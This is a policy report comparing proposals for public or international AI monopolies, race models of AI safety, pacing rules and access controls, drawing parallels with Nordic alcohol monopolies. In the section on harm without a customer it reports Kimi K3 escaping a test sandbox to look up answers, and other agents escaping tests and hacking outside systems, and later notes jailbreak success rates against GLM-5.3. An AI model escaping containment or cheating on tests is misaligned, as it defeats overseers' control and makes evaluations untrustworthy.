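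Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single facility could slow safety research, because many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten labs with independent scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure. They leave aside whether a worldwide moratorium is politically feasible, though this is probably the plan's biggest obstacle.

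### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill's plan, set out in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, has fewer founding members and a much higher threshold. It is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are important to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). Other countries, including China, could join later.

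Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, a threshold 1,000 times MAGIC's. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the model could not automate much AI research. The project would still have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI. MacAskill wants this mainly so that the developer can slow down if AI starts to speed up AI research, when even a pause of a few months could be valuable. The project would own the resulting models but hire one or more companies to build them.

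Members' votes would depend on how much they invested. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that have not attacked members or trained large models without permission. Later members and private companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing a contractor, deploying a model or publishing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together hold 67%, which is just enough. But if companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone too. The plan's summary includes a safeguard: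 major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means at least five countries besides the United States. The draft treaty omits this condition, so whether US allies could still block major decisions depends on which version governments adopt.

The draft treaty defines the project's purpose as safe, secure and beneficial AGI, but it also entitles members to a share of the profits in proportion to their investment. Unlike the Swedish law on the Gothenburg companies, which capped shareholders' returns, the treaty sets no cap, so members would earn more if people used the models more.

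MacAskill tentatively favours an international project but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. In a later footnote he is more doubtful, giving more weight to the possibility that AI research will not speed up so dramatically, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly, since a pause is less valuable if progress is manageable, and companies need less restraint if they lose customers by selling unsafe products. He does not currently plan to continue this research.

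### A partnership that absorbs its rivals

Belfield proposes a partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States, that would approach a monopoly only if its early projects went well. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a computing centre and train one frontier model. If this pilot succeeded, the members would pay for a larger centre and model. Eventually the remaining private and national projects could join. China would stay outside, but the partnership could reassure it by sharing information and allowing inspections.

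Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps later only to the partnership, for a set period. Companies outside it could train smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. The exclusivity would come from control of chips, an essential input, rather than from a ban on training frontier models. A government could tighten or relax that control with each generation of chips.

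The partnership could offer its models to users itself, or transfer them securely to licensed companies and public agencies in each member country. Under the second option, one project would train general-purpose base models, which private firms could compete to adapt and sell. This reverses Sweden's arrangement for alcohol, where private companies compete to make the drinks and a public company sells them. The licensed AI firms would have much the same reasons to advertise and lobby as private liquor shops do.

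Belfield's model for the partnership is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft, in which allies share the cost but the United States has the most control. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The argument for sharing costs is that a frontier training run, which cost $10–100 million in 2024, could cost $10–100 billion within a decade if past trends continue, which few companies could afford. Belfield thinks that power over AI is already heavily concentrated, and that the partnership would reduce the number of leading Western projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. This would still be a large change, and Belfield accepts that it could discourage experiments and add bureaucracy.

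Belfield also ranks the partnership against private projects and a purely American government project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements and do not show how large the differences are.

### A multinational developer with competitors

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an AI governance group at Oxford, proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing, researchers and data in a joint developer. It does not propose giving that developer exclusive rights. The developer is mainly meant to keep member countries from depending on American or Chinese models, so it would be an additional competitor at the frontier.

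That competitor would start far behind. In October 2025 the United States had AI computing capacity equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues accept that members could not match American spending in the short term, but hope shared infrastructure and more efficient methods will make up the difference. They also expect to attract talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who left their home countries decades ago and may not want to return.

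### Public ownership without a monopoly

In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his Senate office, says the companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in shares, which would go into a public fund. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needed a majority but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

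Sanders's office expects the fund to pay a 5% annual dividend. On $7 trillion this comes to $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American.

OpenAI has discussed a much smaller public stake. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of its shares and wanted other AI companies to give up similar stakes. The talks were very preliminary. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake before Sanders announced the bill. But Sanders told NPR (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*) that Altman "was not enthusiastic" about giving up half. The bill does not appear to have become law, and no deal on the 5% stake seems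 to have followed.

Critics fear that a government with shares in AI companies would start to protect them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give the government reasons to make sure the companies never fail. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) point to Norway, where they say public holdings in oil companies have held back action on climate change. They prefer taxing AI and building public models to compete with private ones.

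A larger stake would change the government's incentives more. For every $100 of taxable profit, an American company owes $21 in federal corporate tax. If the government also owned 5% of the company, it would have a claim on about $4 of the remaining $79, bringing its total interest to about $25. With a 50% stake, its total interest would be about $60. OpenAI's suggestion would therefore change the government's incentives only a little, as Japan's stake in its tobacco company does, while Sanders's bill would nearly triple the government's interest in AI profits. The annual payments could also make many voters protective of those profits, as Finnish sports clubs and charities became protective of gambling revenue.

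*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) suggests turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. National laboratories would develop the models, while the data centres would operate like public water or electricity utilities. The proposal is consistent with Schneier and Sanders's objection to a 50% stake, because a public agency has no share price to protect and they want its mandate to be usefulness to the public. Other private AI companies could continue, so this would not be a monopoly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had failed by December 2026.

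### What the proposals would monopolise

| Proposal | Exclusivity | Ownership | Mandate | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Yes, above the training cap | Member states | Safe AI, shared benefits | Development |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes, except for runs it approves | Countries and private investors | Safe AGI, with profits for investors | Development |
| Belfield's partnership | Possibly, at a late stage | Allied governments and companies | Safe and secure AI, shared costs | Development, perhaps with licensed sellers |
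| Multinational blueprint | No | Member states jointly | Members' independence | Development |
| Senator Sanders's bill | No | 50% public | Public control and dividends | Development and access |
| OpenAI's suggestion | No | 5% public | Sharing AI's profits | Development and access |
| Schneier and Sanders's agencies | No | Fully public | Usefulness to the public | Development and access |

The plans that grant exclusive rights would all monopolise development, whereas the Nordic alcohol monopolies cover only retail. None of these proposals would create an AI version of Systembolaget, a single public seller of models built by competing private companies.

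Still, a development monopoly holds the only copies of its models, so it controls who can use them unless it publishes them or transfers them to others. The evidence from Nordic liquor shops therefore has some bearing on how MAGIC would share its models, but not on how it would build them.

### The case for private companies

Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that private companies should develop AGI under government regulation, with people and governments around the world free to buy shares in them. Governments would promise not to nationalise these companies or tax them punitively. They could still ban unsafe products and stop work on more advanced models until the companies met safety standards.

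Part of the argument is about fairness, since a project owned by the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. Bostrom compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans shared the project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for worldwide ownership of company shares is 0.90 to 0.92. Private ownership would be slightly less unequal, and taxes on AI profits would spread the benefits further.

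This comparison is about who receives the money, but control could be much more concentrated. One version of Bostrom's plan has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and could give the 1,000-vote shares to founders. If the three classes made up 89%, 10% and 1% of the shares, that 1% would carry about 84% of the votes. Bostrom says the vote numbers are only illustrative and would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely spread.

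The fairness argument is also stronger against an American monopoly than against MAGIC, which would share its benefits among all member countries. Bostrom's main objection to international projects is feasibility. Governments with power over AI may not want to give it up, treaties take years to negotiate, and international organisations are often slow. When Bostrom wrote, no government or international organisation was publicly known to run a frontier AI project. Company law already exists, and wealthy shareholders in many countries would have a personal interest in defending it. But they might also use their influence against safety rules that threatened their profits.

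Bostrom does not object to monopoly as such. In one version of the plan, governments would help a single private company take the lead by giving it subsidies, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. Bostrom is neutral between this and a market with several companies, but points out that a company with rivals is less able to keep harmful products off the market, because a rival may sell them. Bostrom is therefore closer to MAGIC's supporters on exclusivity than the dispute over public ownership might suggest.

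## Would a single public developer end the race to build more capable AI?

A single public developer would end the race only among the companies it replaced. In simple models of such races, ending that competition removes most of the reason to cut corners on safety. But an American or allied monopoly would still have Chinese competitors, usually no more than a year behind, and its own government might hurry it for military or commercial reasons. A speed limit on every developer could slow progress about as much as a monopoly, though it would also be hard to extend to China.

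An AI race here means a contest in which developers spend less time or effort on safety because a rival may get ahead. Companies can compete hard on price, for example, without racing in this sense.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the classic model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

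A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/µ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, they choose full safety.

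The table gives the risk of disaster from the model's formulas when µ is 1.

| Whose capability each team knows | Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Nobody's | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 42% | 53% | 67% |

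More teams mean more risk in every row. Knowing rivals' capabilities also adds risk, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. More teams can reduce the risk, though, if skill matters much more than skimping on precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams skimp in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. But the risk is already small in such cases, and Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging teams to merge is usually the most helpful way to reduce their number.

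In the model, a team with no rivals gains nothing by cutting safety, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero. This result follows from the assumptions that disasters happen only when a team skimps on safety and that a team's only reason to hurry is to beat the others. A real sole developer might take every precaution it knew of and still cause a disaster, or it might have other reasons to hurry.

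### How far the comparison with advertising holds

A single AI developer would restore the precautions because it would have no rival to lose to, just as a single owner of both cigarette brands in the earlier example would cancel their campaigns.

Merging does more good in the AI case because a cigarette company pays for its own campaign, whereas an AI disaster also destroys what the other developers have built. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both the contest and this shared danger, over the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for improving its AI. Faster research gives a lab a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research to catch up.

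| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with speed not affecting who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under the common rule that suits them best | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% starting risk is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Ending the contest for the prize accounts for 39% to 91% of the fall from 75% to 6%, depending on whether Gan removes the contest or the shared danger first.

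By the same formulas, a sole developer would choose the 69-month pace, because it would have no rival to take the prize from and would bear all of the danger to the industry's investment. But the model assumes a fixed prize that some lab will win, so labs compete only to take it from each other. More capable AI also brings in new customers and can make an army stronger. A cigarette monopolist would still run an advertising campaign if it recruited enough new smokers, and an AI monopoly might similarly hurry if speed brought enough new customers or military strength.

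Gan's formulas give an estimate of how strong that motive would have to be. Apart from the contest, a lab loses 0.25% of the project's value to it for each month of delay. If a sole developer lost 5% a month instead, it would choose the same pace as the two racing labs, with a 53% risk. At 8.3%, it would go as fast as the three racing labs. A finance ministry waiting for dividends would be unlikely to lose 5% of the project's value every month, but a defence ministry that believed a hostile country was a few months behind might think it was losing more than that.

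A public owner could also have a reason to develop AI more slowly. Gan's labs count only their own losses from a catastrophe, as a private monopoly would. A government could tell its developer to count everyone else's losses too, but that would depend on the developer's mandate, not its exclusive rights.

### The race with China

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the country could not pause because China would not. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That is an enmity close to 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such fears could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

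The first table suggests that greater hostility between national monopolies could cancel most of the benefit of having fewer teams. If five developers with an enmity of 0.5 are replaced by two national projects with an enmity of 1, the risk stays at 67% when all teams know each other's capabilities, and falls from 72% to 67% when each knows only its own. This comparison is too pessimistic if American companies and their Chinese competitors are already as hostile to each other as their governments are.

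Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson study the question without a formal model in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a single project to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete with each other, and regulation could also reduce racing if the companies stayed separate.

It is unclear whether a single American project would intensify or ease the race with China. Pooling the West's computing power could give the United States a longer lead, which would leave it more room to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or obstructing the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the American project. And a government that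 had set up a monopoly to beat China would find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, even if it was well ahead.

Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a monopoly would end competition on safety. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research to seem responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes how this works in hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

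Amodei has an interest in believing this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races to build more capable models in order to lead on safety, which encourages other companies to race too. The alcohol monopolies suggest that a public body can keep high standards without competitors, since Systembolaget's staff check ages very reliably. But it is clear what a good age check involves, while researchers are still working out how to make powerful AI safe. If a sole developer chose the wrong method, no competitor would be using a different one.

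Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising Western development would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that nobody should be sure either way, and they think a well-designed version of either arrangement would be much better than a badly designed one. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who accepted Gan's estimate of 75% would give much more weight to slowing the race.

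### How much time could a monopoly buy?

MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly because it would give the developer a chance to slow down. In his note for Forethought, he explains that this would matter most when AI starts to speed up AI research. Once AI systems can do research themselves, they can do far more safety work than human researchers could, so an extra month then would allow more of it than an extra month now. A monopoly could also hold back the most dangerous uses of AI while speeding up uses with less military value.

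If China stays outside, the time available depends on how far behind it is, and the gap in computing power is large. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. The gap is similar across the whole industry. According to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

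A fourteenfold advantage in the size of one data centre has not given the United States a lead of years in the best models. Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a trade-press analysis, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), puts the possible gap at up to nine months. China is also building power stations quickly, which could help it catch up, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026).

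A lead of 6 to 12 months would be enough for the few months' pause MacAskill has in mind. It could matter more than its length suggests, because progress speeds up in Gan's scenario and three racing labs cover the second half of the distance in only about three months. But the 69-month pace takes 51 months longer than the race, and a Western monopoly would be overtaken in that time unless China slowed down too. If the delay is limited to a year, the risk in the model is still 47%.

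In November 2026 Anthropic tried slowing down by itself. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In an announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. He called six weeks a very substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

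Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A public monopoly that trained new models less often but kept its researchers working at full speed would also delay dangerous capabilities very little, even with no competitors.

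Lifland also doubts that a slowdown by the United States alone would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. On that view, a worldwide monopoly like MAGIC fits the problem better than one run by the United States and its allies.

### Is slower progress a cost or the aim?

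Economists would usually count slow innovation as a drawback of monopoly. For advocates of MAGIC, it is partly the purpose, just as Nordic state liquor shops are meant to reduce sales. But slower AI progress may deprive people of medical cures, whereas drinking less mostly means giving up something they enjoy. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

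Whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. In Gan's scenario, the common rule with at most a year's delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 53%. That would be worthwhile even if waiting halved the value of everything AI could do. But Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. If the risk were 5% and a year's delay lowered it to 4%, the chance of a good outcome would rise by about 1%, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced AI's value by less than that. Gan's discount rate of 3% a year would by itself outweigh the gain.

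Delay also helps only if labs learn from safety research in the meantime. In Gan's model, if they learned nothing, slowing down would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer, and even labs under a common rule would choose to hurry. Amodei makes a similar point about the 2023 proposals for a pause. He thinks the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

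How a monopoly slows down therefore matters. During a deliberate pause, safety researchers could keep working, and users could get more of the existing computing power because the developer would need less of it for new models. Bureaucracy would slow safety research too, and it would use up the lead over China steadily rather than saving it for near the end, when the time would be most valuable.

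### Speed limits for every developer

The United States banned broadcast cigarette advertising without creating a monopoly. The ban applied to every company, so none lost customers to a rival by obeying it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for something similar. It describes the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all of them together.

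In Gan's model, such a rule, applied to all labs, reduces the risk far more than one company's restraint. If only one of three labs adopts the slow pace, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects it not to slow the race.

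Like the cigarette companies after the ban, AI companies would compete in whatever ways a rule still allowed. Gan finds that if every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, but can still choose its speed, the labs put even more into capability research. The risk falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

Amodei's proposed law would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but both sets of estimates use the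 AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

Another option is to let companies proceed only if outside auditors accept their argument that a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a dangerously capable model. Auditors under pressure to let progress continue would end up approving weak arguments, a form of capture. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation.

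A monopoly would need much of the same enforcement as a common rule for several companies. MAGIC would still have to find and stop anyone training a model above its cap, though inspections would be easier with only one permitted developer. Under a common rule, each company could gain a lead by secretly breaking it, and all of them could lobby to relax it. A sole developer would have no domestic competitor to gain a lead over by cheating, which is probably the monopoly's best advantage over a common rule.

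Neither arrangement would slow a country that refused to take part. If China and the United States agreed on a treaty, they could use it to limit several developers instead of creating a single one. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Governments might find such a treaty easier to accept than MAGIC because they would not have to close their own AI projects.

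## Would a public monopoly on access reduce harm from AI use?

A public body that controlled access to AI could probably reduce some harms that grow with use, such as loneliness linked to chatbots. It could also keep a dangerous model away from most criminals, but only until someone published a comparable model for anyone to download. It would do little about accidents inside AI companies. Licensed companies under the same rules could probably prevent about as much harm, with less risk of keeping useful models from people.

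### What an access monopoly might look like

None of the proposals for public AI bodies resembles Systembolaget, so the design here is hypothetical. Private companies would keep training models and competing to make the best ones, but a public agency would have the sole right to offer frontier models to users. Any company could still sell weaker models, as Swedish grocers can sell weak beer.

The table pairs the main features of the Nordic alcohol monopolies, as WHO describes them, with possible equivalents for AI.

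| Nordic alcohol monopolies | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Sole right to sell drinks above a set strength | Sole right to offer models above a set capability |
| Few shops and short hours | Limits on each person's use, perhaps with night-time closing for teenagers |
| One transparent pricing scheme, with no discounts | The developer's price plus a fixed markup, with no free trials |
| No advertising or promotion | No advertising, and no messages urging people to come back |
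| Age checks, and no sales to drunk customers | Identity checks, and extra vetting for dangerous abilities |
| Managers' pay does not depend on sales | Managers' pay does not depend on how much people use AI |
| Money for independent research | Money and usage data for independent research |

Systembolaget gives about 10 million kronor a year to alcohol research through an independent council. An AI agency could learn more by setting different limits for randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results.

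A liquor shop cannot control how a customer uses a bottle after buying it. An AI agency that ran the models on its own computers would handle every request, so it could block a dangerous one or end a very long session. It would also hold a record of what millions of people had asked.

Many people use AI inside other companies' products, such as a travel site's customer service. The agency would therefore have to supply businesses as well as individuals, much as Canada's public liquor agencies supply restaurants. It would depend on those businesses to check ages and avoid promotion, so even a public monopoly would involve some licensing.

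### Harm that grows with use

Limits on alcohol work because people who drink less usually come to less harm, and the same may be true of chatbots. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the survey could not show whether AI made them lonely or they used AI because they were already lonely.

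Companion chatbots may both worsen and ease loneliness. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a summary published by an app maker, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. In short experiments, though, a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did.

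*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of cause. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, then blocked a randomly chosen half from using AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the others, about enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to the 46th. They also met more people face to face, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

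Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some of the effect may come from expecting to feel better. Their emotional state did not change significantly.

An access monopoly would presumably reduce loneliness by less than this, since it would limit AI use without stopping it. Restricting only companion apps could not achieve the same result either, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks.

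The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a daily limit would help much. The effect was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. If that holds up, chatbots differ from alcohol, where the amount consumed matters a great deal. But everyone in the study was already a regular user, and they estimated their own daily use.

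Disinterested management would matter more for chatbots funded by advertising than for those funded by subscriptions. Suppose a message costs a company 1 cent to answer. If the company shows 2 cents' worth of advertising with each answer, it gains a cent each time and has good reason to prolong the conversation. If the user has instead already paid for the month, each extra message costs the company a cent and brings in no extra revenue. The subscription company still has a reason to keep people attached, because it wants them to renew. A government could remove the advertising motive without creating a monopoly, by banning advertisements in chatbots.

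### Harm from a single misuse

A single customer may be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. An access monopoly that reduced everyone's AI use by a tenth might make many people slightly less lonely, but it would not stop a criminal who needed the model for an afternoon. Higher prices would not help much either, because a criminal who expects to steal a lot of money can afford them. The alcohol research on shops, hours and prices therefore has almost no bearing on this kind of harm.

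The evidence on age checks is more relevant, because an AI agency could check identities in a similar way. If its checks were as reliable as Systembolaget's, they would stop 97% of would-be attackers. If 20 attackers each tried once, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. With 100 attackers, it is about 95%.

How much this matters depends on whether the damage grows with each successful attack. If each attacker would rob a different company, the checks prevent 97% of the robberies on average. If one successful attack, such as a severe one on a power grid, would do most of the damage that all of them could do together, the checks prevent about half of the expected damage with 20 attackers and very little with 100.

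Identity checks also don't show what someone intends to do. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software. The agency could offer models' strongest hacking abilities only to organisations it had vetted, but it would then turn away some honest engineers at small firms.

One advantage of exclusivity is that a customer the agency had banned for attempted hacking could not simply move to a competitor, just as a gambler who reaches Norsk Tipping's loss limit cannot. Licensed companies could achieve something similar by sharing a list of banned customers.

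### Harm without a customer

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, got out of a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) during a test in 2026 and looked up the answers online, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). According to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers have also disclosed cases of AI agents escaping from tests and hacking outside systems.

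A retail monopoly has little control over such accidents, because they can happen before a model goes on sale. Similarly, Systembolaget cannot prevent a fire at a distillery. The research on liquor shops also does not help predict how often AI tests will go wrong.

The agency would have some indirect influence as the only buyer of frontier models, because it could refuse to offer a company's models unless the company tested them securely. This would put strong pressure on a developer that depended on sales to the public, but less on one that mainly wanted its best model for its own research. A government could instead require secure testing by law, which would also cover models that companies never sell.

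### How Anthropic restricted its own model

A company can restrict access to a model without any monopoly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish by itself. Exploits are programs that break into systems through their flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

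In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had moved from choosing its customers to limiting what they could do with the model. Most people waited only about two months for a model of this class.

The first restriction gave defenders a head start because attackers could not get a comparable model elsewhere. That changed when the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai at first gave it only to trusted partners, but its weights were public by late September. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past those of the Claude models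 tested.

GLM-5.3 is still weaker than the leading models at longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

An American access monopoly would probably not have extended the five-month head start, because it would have had no power over Z.ai. It would have mattered more if an American competitor had wanted to release a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic's restraint did not bind other companies, and Anthropic could end it at any time. A law requiring every developer to vet customers or use safeguards would solve both problems without a public seller.

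### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models are the main source of supply outside a monopoly. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a good test of how far a careful developer can reduce a model's dangerous abilities before release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

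Another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. A criminal who found Kimi too limited could download it instead, and neither company can recall a copy once someone has it. An access monopoly could refuse to offer either model, but that would stop only people willing to obey the monopoly.

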